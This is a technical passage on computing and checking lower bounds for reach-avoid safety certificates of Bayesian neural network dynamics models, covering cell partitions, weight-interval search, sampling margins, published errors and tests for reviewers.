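$$K_k(q) = \sum_{l=1}^{s} P(B_l) \sum_{j=1}^{r} m_{j,l} \int_{\hat H_j} p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

The proof is the same as before, with the inner integral split into $s$ parts. For $x = 0.5$, six noise boxes, each $\sigma$ wide, from $-3\sigma$ to $3\sigma$, raise the bound from 0.826 to 0.949. The program adds the noise after the network pass, so the extra boxes require only extra lookups. However, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension. For the puck, six per dimension would mean 1,296 lookups for each weight interval, and two per dimension would mean 16.

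### Cell shape and output boxes

For most certification runs, Wicker and colleagues used cells of width 0.02 in each position and 0.08 in each velocity. The velocity range from −0.5 to 0.1 needs eight cells of that width, but the puck's largest policy tables have only five entries per velocity. The certification partition therefore probably had more than the 30,625 cells assumed in the running-time estimate above.

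Along one axis of the puck's motion, with a fixed action, the next position is the old one plus 0.35 times the velocity. With these cell widths, the output box therefore spans $0.02 + 0.35 \times 0.08 = 0.048$ in position, or 2.4 position cells, before adding any noise or weight uncertainty. It spans $0.93 \times 0.08 \approx 0.074$ in velocity.

The reachable states do not fill this box. A puck moving fast in the positive direction also ends up farther along, so the reachable set is a slanted strip that covers about 42% of the rectangle for one axis and 17% of the box for both axes together. The smallest next-step bound may come from the other 83%, where the puck can't go. Any method that ends in a box has this problem, whether it uses IBP or LBP.

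Cell shape affects the size of the box. Halving the velocity widths reduces the spread of the next position from 0.048 to 0.034, while halving the position widths reduces it to 0.038. Either change multiplies the number of cells by four. With the number of cells fixed, the smallest possible spread is 0.047, which occurs when the position widths are about 0.35 times the velocity widths. By this measure, the published widths are almost optimal. This calculation takes little compute and can be used to choose cell widths for a new system, with a simulator or the BNN's mean prediction in place of the equations.

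### Weight samples and the margin

If the weight intervals for each cell hold only a share $c$ of the posterior, the rest counts as failure at every backward step. These losses compound as the noise factor does. With $c = 0.9$, six steps multiply the bound by $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$.

For the cart's near cell at time 1, the bound is sensitive to the margin $\rho_w$. A single weight interval centred on the mean, 0.4, gives a bound of 0.31 with a margin of 0.02, 0.57 with a margin of 0.04 and 0.66 with a margin of 0.048. With a margin of 0.05, the output box reaches 0.2508, just past the edge of the goal, so the interval fails the test and the bound is 0.

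In their 2021 experiments, Wicker and colleagues varied the number of samples and the margin for a simulated car with 23 state variables and two actions. The property required only that a single action not move the car away from the goal. The bound rose with both settings, though they warn that too large a margin makes it worse. Both increases help when uncovered weight mass is the main loss, which we would expect for a network of this size. It has 128 hidden units and about 6,300 weights. If the posterior is Gaussian with independent weights, a box centred on the mean must extend 3.9 standard deviations either side in every weight to hold half of the probability.

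The study doesn't give the best margin for other tasks, because that margin depends on how much room the output box has inside the target. It also notes that the car model's uncertainty showed no interpretable pattern and may be poorly calibrated. More samples bring the bound closer to the model's true probability but do not improve the model.

A different search for safe weights may also tighten the bound without more weight samples. In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten et al. (2024) search for safe weights by iteratively expanding intervals using the network's gradient. Their bounds were up to 40% tighter than earlier ones on standard image benchmarks. The search works with any method for computing the output boxes, so it could replace the sampling loop in the reach-avoid algorithm.

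### Deeper networks

Depth also loosens the bound, because IBP puts a new box around the output of every layer. Suppose one layer rotates a square of inputs by 45 degrees and the next rotates it back, so the output is the original square. IBP puts a box around the tilted square that is $\sqrt 2$ times as wide as the original, and the second rotation widens the box by another factor of $\sqrt 2$. The final box is twice as wide as the true range, and another such pair of layers doubles it again.

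To measure the effect of depth, Wicker and colleagues trained BNNs with one, two and three hidden layers of 12 units each on the puck layout with a single obstacle. The models had roughly equal training losses and the learned policies looked similar. They kept the partition and the number of weight samples the same, and averaged the bounds over half of the state space:

| Hidden layers | Weights and biases | Average bound |
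|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 0.811 |
| 2 | 292 | 0.763 |
| 3 | 448 | 0.621 |
| 3, with more weight samples | 448 | 0.867 |

The extra samples increased the running time by a factor of 1.5, and many states whose bound had been 0 now had bounds above 0.6.

Wicker and colleagues conclude that the bound becomes more conservative with depth. The last row suggests that most of the drop came from uncovered weight mass rather than wider output boxes, since extra samples do not narrow a box. For a Gaussian posterior, the number of weights alone could explain the pattern. An interval extending three standard deviations either side of the mean in every weight holds 69% of the posterior for the one-layer network, 45% for two layers and 30% for three.

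The default was HMC, for which the explanation must be slightly different. If the program tests only some of the stored samples but gives each a posterior weight of $1/M$, the untested ones count as failures, and testing more raises the bound. If it instead divides by the number of samples tested, testing more should leave the bound about the same on average.

The experiment does not separate the two effects of depth, because it did not include reruns of the one- and two-layer networks with more samples. A fair comparison would test every stored sample for each network. The caveat about the $\eta^{nm}$ ceiling also applies to these averages, which look high for a run with $\eta = 0.99$.

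The amount of training also affects the bound, but unlike the other settings in this section, it changes the model and therefore the probability that the method is trying to bound. On the same layout, a BNN trained with variational inference for 10 passes over the data made large errors in its ten-step predictions. The errors were still considerable after 50 passes, and the predictions approached the true motion after 250 and 1,500. The certified bounds also improved with more training.

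### Zero bounds behind obstacles

In the obstacle task of the 2021 experiments, Wicker and colleagues found a region directly behind the obstacle where the certified probability was 0, although simulated trajectories from there reached the goal safely. They attribute the difference to the lower bound being conservative. On the later Zigzag layout for the puck, 81.5% of simulated trajectories succeeded under the learned policy, but only 19.3% of states had a bound above 0.

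The recursion explains how such regions arise. A weight interval contributes nothing to a cell's bound if its output box touches an obstacle. If this happens for every interval, the bound is 0, and the cell acts as an obstacle in the calculation for the previous time step. The zeros can spread backward in this way until they reach cells from which the policy steers well clear of the region. A simulated puck can pass safely within a few centimetres of a corner, but its cell may still have a bound of 0 because the output boxes must cover the cell's full range of velocities and noise.

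Small cells help along the edges of obstacles and in the gaps between them, where the bound for one cell affects the bounds for many others. Lowering $\eta$ for these cells also helps, because a narrower noise box may no longer touch the obstacle. The bound also depends on the policy. In a harder version of Zigzag for a car-like agent, the controller tended to steer upward, which made the region below the goal easier to certify. Smaller cells help only to a limited extent if the policy cuts corners around obstacles.

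### High dimensions

Making the partition ten times finer takes ten times as much computation in one dimension, but 10,000 times as much for the puck, whose state has four dimensions. Any improvement that needs smaller cells everywhere therefore soon requires too much computation.

One remedy is to divide only the safety-critical variables, as the 2021 experiments did. It makes sense to leave a variable undivided if its full range barely widens the output box in the divided variables. The puck's velocities are poor candidates, because if a cell covered the whole velocity range of 0.6, the next position would vary by $0.02 + 0.35 \times 0.6 = 0.23$, or more than 11 position cells. A sensor direction that doesn't affect the motion is a better choice, but the network has still learned some weight for it, and IBP multiplies the range of that weight by the full range of directions. The next value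 of an undivided variable must also stay within the range that the cells cover, or the program has to count the step as a failure.

Wicker and colleagues also tested versions of the puck with more dimensions and still obtained a bound of about 0.5 with 48. This bound covers only one step, toward a goal that moves closer to the final goal at each step, so the program needed to consider only the cells that the puck could reach in one step. The result therefore does not show that the backward pass works in 48 dimensions, and they say that certifying the whole state space in such high dimensions is infeasible.

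The noise factor also partly explains why the bound is low. The paper describes the $n$-dimensional version by $3n$ numbers, for position, velocity and action. If the 48 dimensions include the actions, there are 32 state variables, and at $\eta = 0.99$ the one-step bound is at most $0.99^{32} \approx 0.72$. If all 48 are state variables, it is at most 0.62. A larger $\eta$ would probably have been better here.

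### Uneven and adaptive cells

Most of the benefit of smaller cells comes from a few places, so a program can start with a coarse partition and split only the cells that matter. The refinement proof covers this case, so the splits never lower the bounds. If the program splits 10% of the puck's cells into 16 parts each, the number of cells grows by a factor of 2.5, compared with 16 if it splits every cell.

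Under the smallest-value rule, the program can find the cells to split by recording, for every weight interval, which destination cell supplied the smallest next-step bound. Cells that appear often in this record and have low bounds keep the bounds of many other cells low, so the program should split them first. In the cart example, the near cell supplies the smallest value for 93% of the weights from the far cell, and splitting it once raised the bound from 0.763 to 0.858. After a split, the output boxes of the other cells stay the same, so a program that has stored them only needs to repeat the lookups.

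Theoretical error bounds can also guide the choice of cells. *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) replaces a continuous process with a finite Markov chain on cells and bounds the error in advance. In a one-dimensional example, the error is at most 86.8 times the cell width plus a term that depends on how far the partitioned interval extends. With a different parameter value, the interval is smaller but the factor is 198.6, so a smaller state space does not necessarily need fewer cells. The paper notes that computing errors locally, from how quickly the process's density changes in each region, would give better bounds. Small cells would then be needed only where the density changes quickly.

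Such limits are very conservative. To bring the first term below 0.01 in the example with the factor 86.8, the cells must be about 0.0001 wide, so one dimension needs more than 20,000 of them. The backward pass needs no such limit, because the table of cell bounds is itself a guarantee, however coarse the partition. The local errors can sensibly be used to rank the cells for splitting, and the resulting bounds then measure how much each split achieved.

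## Checking that the result is a valid lower bound

The settings in the previous section change how tight the bound is, but they cannot make it false as long as the program does what the proof assumes. A reviewer who receives a finished table of cell bounds has to check that condition, which takes much less work than computing the table. Each entry depends only on the row for the next time step, the policy, the posterior and the entry's weight intervals, so a second program can recompute it alone. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a random sample of 300 includes at least one wrong entry with 95% probability. At the 1.3 core-seconds per entry estimated for the puck, recomputing the sample takes less than seven minutes on one core.

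The second program should share no code with the first, because a mistake in shared code would affect both. The reviewer also needs the noise level $\sigma$, because a value that is too small makes the noise box too narrow, and they cannot detect this from $\eta$ alone.

A reviewer who can run the original program can also feed it altered inputs. Most mistakes then show up quickly:

| What to check | Sign of failure |
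|---|---|
| Each level counts at its lower end | Safe cells have positive bounds when the goal is empty |
| No weight interval counts twice | The bound rises when every interval appears twice in the list |
| A cell counts as goal only if all of it is in the goal | Bounds drop when the cells on the goal's edge are halved |
| The output box includes every cell it touches | The bound stays positive with a one-cell obstacle in the middle of the box |
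| The action box covers the whole cell | The policy's action at some corner of the cell lies outside the box |
| The interval probabilities fit the posterior | They exceed the share of posterior draws that land in the intervals |
| Rounding cannot flip a test | Bounds change when the output boxes widen by a tiny amount |
| The time index is right | A cell outside the goal has a positive bound when $N = 0$ |
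| A sampled posterior is tested in full | The bound changes from run to run |
| The noise factor is present | A bound exceeds the ceiling $\eta^{nm}$ |

### Levels and the index slip

The recursion multiplies the posterior probability of each projecting weight set by $v_{i-1}$, the lower end of its range of next-step bounds. The 2024 journal article by Wicker and colleagues has the correct $v_{i-1}$ in the definition of the recursion and the closing sentence of the soundness proof, but $v_i$ in the theorem on choosing policies and the last formula of the proof. The 2021 paper and the preprint contain the same error.

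The soundness theorem still holds, because the induction justifies using $v_{i-1}$. The pseudocode is also unaffected, because the certification algorithm multiplies by the threshold $v_1$, the lower end of the upper range, and the algorithm that picks actions uses the smallest next-step bound. However, someone who writes a program from the theorem on choosing policies could compute an invalid lower bound.

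The error can be large. In the worked example of a cart braking toward a dock, the true probability of docking from the far cell (0.75 to 1 metre) one step before the end is at most 0.099. For weights with 74% of the posterior probability, the cart misses the goal from every state in the cell, so with levels 0, 0.5 and 1 these weights belong to the range from 0 to 0.5. The correct rule counts them at 0 and gives a bound of 0.0002. The misprinted rule counts them at 0.5 and gives $0.99 \times (0.0002 + 0.5 \times 0.741) \approx 0.367$, which exceeds the true probability at every state in the cell.

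The easiest test is to run the program with an empty goal. The true probability is then 0 everywhere, so a correct program returns only zeros. With the same levels, the misprinted rule would give the puck a bound of up to 0.48 in every safe cell, even in cells from which every network drives it into an obstacle.

### Overlapping weight intervals

In the cart example, the first draw gave the weight interval $[0.40, 0.44]$, with posterior probability 0.288. Suppose the next draw gives $[0.39, 0.43]$, with probability 0.305. These probabilities sum to 0.593, but the intervals overlap, and their union $[0.39, 0.44]$ has probability only 0.367. After multiplying by the noise factor, the bound for the near cell is 0.587 if the program adds the probabilities and 0.364 if it measures the union.

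The wrong bound is still below 0.968, the true probability at the worst state in this cell, so comparing bounds with simulations alone would not reveal the mistake. With ten such intervals the sum could exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability, but a sum below 1 does not show that the intervals are disjoint. A better test is to list every interval twice and check that the program returns the same bound, since the union has not changed.

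The 2024 pseudocode requires the accepted intervals to be disjoint, but the pseudocode in the 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues does not. Both correctly integrate the posterior over the union of the intervals. The mistake arises when a program replaces that integral with a sum of erf products without first removing the overlaps.

When Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) rejects a proposed move, it records the current weight vector again, so the list of $M$ samples can contain exact copies. Each copy has probability $1/M$ and should be counted. If a program deletes copies as overlaps, it loses some of the posterior probability, and the bound is still sound but lower than necessary.

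### Cells on the edge of a region

A cell that lies partly in the goal must not start with the bound 1, and a cell that contains any unsafe state must have the bound 0 at all times. Classifying each cell by its centre is a common shortcut that can break these rules. Suppose the cart's grid has a cell from 0.18 to 0.30. Its centre, 0.24, is inside the goal, which ends at 0.25, so the program treats the whole cell as goal. One step before the end, the bound for a cell from 0.30 to 0.50 is then 0.989, which exceeds the true probability of 0.968 at 0.50.

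Splitting the edge cell in half reveals the error. The farther half has its centre at 0.27, so it no longer counts as goal, and the bound drops to 0.71. Under the conditions in the previous section, splitting cells never lowers a correct bound, so any drop needs an explanation.

Obstacles smaller than an output box cause a similar problem. If the program looks up next-step bounds only at the corners of the box, it can miss an obstacle in the middle. It has to look up every cell that the box touches, even cells that share only a face with it.

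The bound must also account for policy boundaries that fall inside a cell. The initial policies for two puck layouts are tables with five entries for each velocity, while the certification cells are 0.08 wide in velocity. If the five entries divide the velocity range of 0.6 evenly, each is 0.12 wide, and two of the eight cells along each velocity axis contain states from two table entries. The program must include both actions for these cells. If it uses only the action at the centre, it certifies a policy that differs from the real one in part of the cell.

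Wicker and colleagues also clip velocities to the range from −0.5 to 0.1. This is sound if the model clips the simulated puck's velocity at the same limits. Otherwise, the program must treat any next velocity outside the range as a failure instead of moving it to the nearest cell.

### Interval probabilities and rounding

The erf product gives the probability of a weight interval only if the weights are independent under the posterior. Wicker and colleagues (2023) state it for a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix and refer to standard statistical methods for other Gaussians.

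The product of the individual probabilities can be far too high when weights are correlated. Suppose two weights have a correlation of −0.9, and a weight interval covers everything from their means to five standard deviations above. The product is 0.25, but the true probability is 0.072, because when one weight is above its mean, the other is usually below. For a single interval centred on the posterior mean, the product is a valid lower bound whatever the correlations, by Šidák's inequality. This does not hold for intervals centred on posterior samples.

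This matters for the published variational results because they came from SWAG, which in its standard form includes correlations between weights. SWAG also has a version with independent weights, and the article does not specify which one the experiments used, so a reviewer of a SWAG certificate should ask which version it relies on.

Small rounding errors can matter because each acceptance test is all or nothing. An output box that extends slightly past the edge of the goal may appear to end exactly on it, and the program then accepts the whole weight interval. In the worst case, a sum of 51 products of size up to 1 is off by about 0.00016 in single precision and about $3 \cdot 10^{-13}$ in double precision. To prevent false acceptances, a program can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, or widen each output box by more than the largest possible error. For the puck, whose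 position cells are 0.02 wide, widening by even 0.0002 has almost no effect on the bound.

### Posteriors made of samples

With an HMC posterior, the share of accepted samples is an exact probability only for the finite list of stored samples, and only if the program tests all of them. Someone may want a guarantee for the posterior from which the samples came, rather than for the list. The count is then an estimate, and the bound needs a safety margin. As before, $m(w)$ is the smallest next-step bound that the network with weights $w$ can reach from the cell. The proof needs the average $E[m(w)]$ over the whole posterior, and the program has the average $\bar m$ over $M$ draws. If the draws are independent, Hoeffding's inequality says that

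$$\Pr\bigl[\bar m - E[m(w)] \ge t\bigr] \le e^{-2Mt^2}.$$

With 500 samples, the chance that a single entry is more than 0.055 too high is at most 5%. But the table has many entries, and all of them must be right at once. With the puck's $35 \cdot 35 \cdot 5 \cdot 5$ grid and 50 time steps, there are 1,531,250 of them. To keep the total chance of any error below 5%, we divide the 5% equally among them:

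$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1{,}531{,}250 / 0.05)}{2 \cdot 500}} \approx 0.131.$$

The rule for a safe cell becomes

$$K_k(q) = \eta^n \max(0,\ \bar m - t).$$

The program has to subtract this margin at every backward step, so the losses accumulate. Even if every network sends every cell exactly where it should go, the puck's bound with $\eta = 0.99$ falls from 0.83 one step from the goal to 0.52 after three steps, 0.10 after six and 0 after seven. Without the margin, it would be 0.75 after seven steps. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 86,000 samples. Checking fewer cells hardly helps, because the margin depends on the number of entries only through a logarithm. With 100 times fewer entries, the margin is still 0.11.

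The calculation also assumes that the function $m$ was fixed before sampling. This is true for the first backward step, where the next row is just the goal. If the program reuses the same 500 samples for the second step, the next row already depends on them, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. Cells where these samples did well by chance have bounds that are too high, and the program then uses the same samples to estimate how often the system reaches those cells.

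A simple remedy is to draw a new batch of 500 samples for each time step, or 25,000 in total. Given the later rows, $m$ is then fixed before the new batch is drawn. All cells in one row can share a batch, because adding up the error probabilities does not require the errors to be independent. The drawback is that the program must recompute the output boxes at every step.

Choosing a policy adds another source of bias. Wicker and colleagues estimate the value of each of 100 candidate actions from 250 posterior samples and keep the action with the highest estimate. That estimate tends to be too high, so it should not also serve as the certificate. A separate certification run with new samples avoids the problem. If the same 250 samples were used for both selection and certification, the margin would need to cover all 100 candidates and would grow to about 0.21.

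HMC samples are also not independent, because each one starts from the last. The chain approaches the posterior only gradually, and the puck experiments discarded just the first 5 to 25 samples. Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples, so it is better suited to a Gaussian posterior, from which a program can draw independently. Testing single sampled networks, as with HMC, and subtracting the Hoeffding margin also avoids the tiny probabilities of weight intervals in large networks.

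Wicker and colleagues distinguish bounds that always hold from statistical bounds, which hold only with a chosen probability. A certificate that uses Hoeffding's inequality gives a statistical bound, so it should state its confidence level.

### Checking reported numbers against the ceiling

For a given $\eta$, we can compute the ceiling $\eta^{nm}$ from the number of state dimensions $n$ and the smallest number of steps $m$ to the goal. For many systems, the maximum speed gives a lower limit on $m$. The puck moves at most 0.175 per step along each axis, so a cell 0.7 from the goal along one axis needs at least four steps. At $\eta = 0.99$, the cell's lower bound should not exceed 0.85, apart from the small probability that the BNN predicts larger jumps.

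The highest bound in the 2021 paper exceeds even the ceiling for a single step. For a hovercraft with a policy chosen to raise the bound, Wicker and colleagues report an average of 0.9706 over the cells where the simulated trajectories start, which are close to the goal. With the paper's $\eta = 0.99$, the ceiling one step from the goal is $0.99^4 \approx 0.961$ for the four state variables in the hovercraft's equations, or $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$ for the five listed in a table in the supplement.

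There are several possible explanations:

- Some of the starting cells lie inside the goal, where the bound is 1. This would have to be true of at least 25% of them with four state variables, or 40% with five.
- The program used a larger $\eta$ than the paper states. A value of 0.995 would be enough in either case.
- The program multiplied by a different noise factor, for instance $\eta$ once instead of once per dimension.
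- The program counted overlapping weight intervals more than once.

The bound is valid if the excess comes from goal cells, or from a larger $\eta$ with a correspondingly wider noise box. It is unproven if the program left out part of the noise factor or counted intervals twice. The published numbers don't show which of these happened. The index slip alone can't explain the excess, because every $v_i$ is at most 1 and the noise factor still limits the total.

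A value below the ceiling can also be worth questioning. In the same table, the puck's average after synthesis is 0.9595, just under its one-step ceiling of 0.9606. If no starting cell is in the goal, an average this high requires nearly all of them to be one step away and the accepted weight intervals to hold about 99.9% of the posterior. The puck network in that paper has 64 hidden units and about 700 weights. If the posterior is Gaussian with independent weights, every weight's interval, centred on its mean, would have to extend 4.8 standard deviations either side, and the output box would still have to fit in the goal.

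In the 2024 article, the synthesised policy for the second puck layout has a mean bound of 0.597, with a positive bound in 62.4% of states. The mean over these certified states is therefore 0.957, but the bound can be at most 0.923 two steps from the goal. Unless the average includes goal cells, about 90% of the certified states would have to be one step from the goal, which seems unlikely in an arena with three obstacles. Averages should therefore exclude the goal cells, or at least be reported with the number of goal cells included.

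Simulation is another check, but it can only show that a bound is invalid. If 0.96 is a valid bound for a cell, 100 simulated trajectories from that cell should include 10 or more failures less than 1% of the time. A high success rate is weak evidence that the bound is valid, since the true probability is often far above the bound. For the puck's original policy in the 2021 paper, the average bound was 0.444 and the simulated success rate was 0.738, so simulation would not have revealed a mistake that raised the bound by 50%.

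The simulation must also use the BNN, with new weights and noise at each step. The 2024 article is ambiguous about this, because its text describes the simulated trajectories as runs on the BNN, while the caption for the synthesised policies places them in the real environment. A success rate in the real environment is useful, but it cannot confirm or refute a bound on the BNN.

### The model and the real system

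A table that passes all these checks gives a guarantee about the BNN with its posterior and noise. Wicker and colleagues note in the appendix to their 2021 paper that if the posterior is flawed, for example because the inference was too approximate, the certified probabilities may not match the true probability of safety. They consider it sensible to certify a system against one's beliefs about it, and add that better inference methods can handle BNNs with tens of thousands of inputs, given more computation.

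An overconfident posterior can raise the bound. Suppose the cart's posterior has the same mean of 0.4 but a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.05. One step before the end, the bound for the near cell rises from 0.826 to 0.99, because nearly every weight in the posterior now takes the cart into the goal. Both bounds are mathematically correct for their own models. But if the real cart's weight is 0.5, then from a distance of 0.5 it lands on average exactly at the edge of the goal, so it docks only half the time. That weight is two standard deviations from the mean under the original posterior, which is unusual but possible, and ten under the narrow one, which practically rules it out.

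The puck experiments show the same effect. The average bound for the learned policy was 0.399 with variational inference and 0.212 with HMC, whose posterior was much more uncertain. After Wicker and colleagues optimised the policies, the averages rose to 0.762 and 0.789. The variational posterior was still no less overconfident, so similar bounds do not mean that the two models are equally reliable.

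A reviewer can test a posterior on recorded transitions held out from training. If only 70% of the real next states fall within the model's 95% ranges, the posterior is too narrow or the noise level too low, and the bound is probably too high for the real system. The recordings should come from the policy under review. Wicker and colleagues trained the BNN on data from the learned policy and did not retrain it after synthesis, so the synthesized policy may rely on predictions for states that the puck never visited. They mention poorly explored areas around the lower triangles of Zigzag and in the lower right corner of the second layout.

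Finally, the certificate assumes that the model draws new weights at each step. In the earlier two-step example, where half of the networks leave the puck where it is, this raises the probability of success from 0.5 with fixed weights to 0.75. With ten steps, the probability is 0.999 with new weights and still 0.5 with fixed ones. If the real puck follows one unknown law of motion, and the posterior correctly describes the uncertainty about that law, then a bound of 0.999 can be valid for the model even though the real puck has a 0.5 probability of never moving.

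Drawing fresh weights at each step can also make the probability too low. Suppose half of the networks predict that the puck passes left of an obstacle and then moves right into the goal, while the other half predict that it passes right of the obstacle and then moves left into the goal. If the same network is used for both steps, the puck always reaches the goal. With fresh weights, the second step comes from the other half of the networks half the time and moves the puck away from the goal, so the probability is 0.5 instead of 1.

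To measure the difference between resampling the weights at each step and keeping them fixed, a reviewer can simulate trajectories that each use one posterior sample throughout. This takes no more computation than ordinary simulation. If the success rate of these trajectories is below the bound, the certificate is still valid for the resampled process, but it should not count as evidence about a system with fixed dynamics.

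## Tighter one-step certificates and interval Markov models

The backward pass needs only one thing from a one-step certificate. For each safe cell $q$ at time $k$, it needs a number that satisfies

$$K_k(q) \;\le\; \min_{x \in q} \int K_{k+1}(z(\bar x))\; p(\bar x \mid (x,\pi_k(x)), D)\, d\bar x,$$

where $K_{k+1}$ counts as 0 outside $S$ and $G$. If the bounds for time $k+1$ are correct, the integral at $x$ is at most $V_k(x)$, so the new entry is sound however the program found it. Weight intervals of fixed size, tested with IBP, are the simplest way to get such a number, but they often recover only a small part of the right-hand side.

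### Growing the weight intervals

A fixed margin suits some cells and fails for others. If an interval passes the test, a larger one might also have passed, and if it fails, a smaller one might not have. Batten et al. replace the fixed margin with a search. Their simpler algorithm, Pure Iterative Expansion, works as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector $w'$ from the posterior.
2. Test the interval $[w' - \lambda s,\ w' + \lambda s]$, where $s$ lists the posterior standard deviations of the weights and $\lambda$ is a small number.
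3. If the output box fits in the target, test $[w' - 2\lambda s,\ w' + 2\lambda s]$, then $3\lambda s$, and so on.
4. Keep the last interval that passed.

Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion also uses the direction in which each weight moves the output. It assumes that the target is a half-space $a^\top y \ge b$ and computes the gradient of $a^\top f^w(x)$ with respect to the weights at $w'$. If the gradient for a weight is positive, raising that weight moves the output further into the target, so the upper end of its range grows by $(1+\rho)\lambda s_j$ per round and the lower end by only $\lambda s_j$. If the gradient is negative, the two rates swap. If it is zero, as it is for weights that feed an inactive ReLU unit, both ends grow at the faster rate. The gradient is only accurate near $w'$, but the program still tests every interval, so an inaccurate gradient lowers the bound without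 making it unsound.

The cart example has a near cell, which we consider one step before the end, with the first sample at the mean, 0.4, and $\lambda = 0.2$. The interval grows by 0.01 on each side per round and stops at $[0.36, 0.44]$, because with an upper end of 0.45 the cart could miss the dock. The bound is 0.57. Lower weights bring the cart closer to the dock, so the gradient-guided search extends the lower end faster. With $\rho = 1$ it stops at $[0.32, 0.44]$ and gives a bound of 0.73, and with $\rho = 3$ it gives 0.78. The best possible value with this noise box is 0.826.

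Batten et al. compared the methods on image classification and gave each one the same number of LBP calls per image. They tuned the margin of the fixed intervals by grid search. The table gives the average certified probability over the test images for some of their networks.

| Network | Fixed intervals | Expansion | Gradient-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer of 128 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
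| Digits, one hidden layer of 512 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| Digits, two hidden layers of 50 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| Digits, two hidden layers of 512 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| Digits, two hidden layers of 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Colour photographs, convolutional | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

No row of the results table matches the abstract's claim of bounds "up to 40% tighter". The largest gain is 32 percentage points, and the largest ratio is 3.7. Computing the gradients added at most 3.3% to the running time. The gradient-guided version can help a lot on a single input. On one photograph, $\rho = 0.2$ raised the certified probability from 36.5% to 97.8%.

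Batten et al. prove that with the same samples, plain expansion gives a bound at least as high as fixed intervals do, because it starts by testing the same interval. They say the proof for the gradient-guided version is similar, but the argument doesn't carry over. That version's first interval is already larger than the fixed one, so it can fail where the fixed one passes. Also testing the fixed interval and keeping the better result fixes this.

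Expansion doesn't remove the difficulty with many weights. Batten et al. conclude that large networks need single large intervals rather than many small ones, so the result depends heavily on how tight the bound propagation is. Most of their digit networks had very narrow posteriors, with standard deviations of about $10^{-5}$. A dynamics model trained on little data would be a harder case.

The reach-avoid target also differs from a half-space because it is a box with two faces per dimension, so moving the output away from one face moves it toward the opposite one. A program could take the gradient for the face with the smallest margin. This is only a heuristic, but it is as sound as any other choice of interval. An HMC posterior needs no expansion because its intervals have zero width.

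### Counting overlapping intervals correctly

Larger intervals overlap more, and the bound needs the probability of their union. The Bonferroni inequality that subtracts the pairwise overlaps uses the first two terms of the alternating series $S_1 - S_2 + S_3 - \dots$ for this probability, where $S_j$ is the sum of the probabilities of all $j$-fold intersections. Stopping after any even number of terms gives a lower bound. The 2023 extension by Wicker and colleagues prints this series with all the signs reversed.

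More terms are expensive. With 500 intervals there are 124,750 pairs and about 2.6 billion groups of four, and each intersection needs a product over all the weights. A standard inequality by Chung and Erdős uses only the pairs and can't go negative:

$$P\Bigl(\bigcup_i \hat H_i\Bigr) \;\ge\; \frac{\bigl(\sum_i P(\hat H_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \sum_j P(\hat H_i \cap \hat H_j)},$$

where the double sum includes the terms with $i = j$. For disjoint intervals it gives the exact sum. For three identical intervals with probability $p$ it gives $p$ instead of 0.

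The smallest-value rule also has to handle overlapping intervals with different smallest next-step bounds. Sort the intervals so that $m_1 \ge m_2 \ge \dots \ge m_r$, and set $m_{r+1} = 0$. Then

$$K_k(q) = \eta^n \sum_{i=1}^{r} (m_i - m_{i+1})\; P\bigl(\hat H_1 \cup \dots \cup \hat H_i\bigr)$$

is sound, because it credits each weight vector with the highest $m_i$ among the intervals that contain it. Any lower bound on the union probabilities can replace the exact values. For the nested intervals that expansion produces around one sample, the union of the first $i$ is simply the $i$-th, so a program can keep every round of the search instead of only the last. The extension has its own formula for overlapping intervals with different outputs, but it's unsafe to copy. Read literally, and with the signs corrected, it gives 1 for two disjoint intervals with probability 0.5 each and worst outputs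 of 1 and 0. The true average could be 0.5.

Mistakes of this kind have affected published results. Batten et al. found that the code accompanying the 2020 paper on single predictions merges the intervals separately for each weight and then multiplies the merged probabilities. Suppose two weights have standard normal posteriors and the accepted boxes are $[0,1]^2$ and $[-1,0]^2$, whose union has probability 0.233. The code would merge each weight's range to $[-1,1]$ and return $0.683^2 \approx 0.466$, which includes combinations that no test covered. With ten weights, the result would be 512 times too high. Batten et al. showed the code to two machine-learning specialists without mentioning a possible error, and both found the same one.

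The method in the 2020 paper is correct, but its reported numbers are overestimates. The aircraft bounds of 0.97 to 0.9999 quoted earlier should be treated as unproven until someone recomputes them. The same mistake could explain why some variational bounds in the 2021 reach-avoid experiments look too high for networks of that size, although nothing published confirms that those experiments used the faulty function. The mistake doesn't fully explain the 2023 aircraft results, because five typical samples with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations and 1,255 weights would give only about 0.09 under the faulty formula, compared with the reported 0.98.

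### Averaging layer by layer

As we saw for the puck, taking the worst case over a weight interval can make the output box far wider than the spread of the output under the posterior. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by averaging over the weights of one layer at a time.

BNN-DP bounds the smallest and largest values, over a set of inputs $T$, of an average over the posterior:

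$$\min_{x \in T} \mathbb E_w\bigl[h(f^w(x))\bigr] \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{x \in T} \mathbb E_w\bigl[h(f^w(x))\bigr].$$

In the published experiments, $h$ is the output itself for regression and the vector of class probabilities for classification. The method computes the average with a backward recursion over the layers of one network. Let $W_0, \dots, W_K$ be the weights of the layers, with the biases included, and let $z$ be the output of hidden layer $\ell$, or the input $x$ if $\ell = 0$. Define

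$$U_K(z) = \mathbb E_{W_K}\bigl[h(W_K (z,1))\bigr], \qquad U_{\ell-1}(z) = \mathbb E_{W_{\ell-1}}\bigl[U_\ell(a(W_{\ell-1}(z,1)))\bigr].$$

Then $U_0(x)$ is the average we want. The recursion requires the weights of different layers to be independent under the posterior, as they are in most variational methods.

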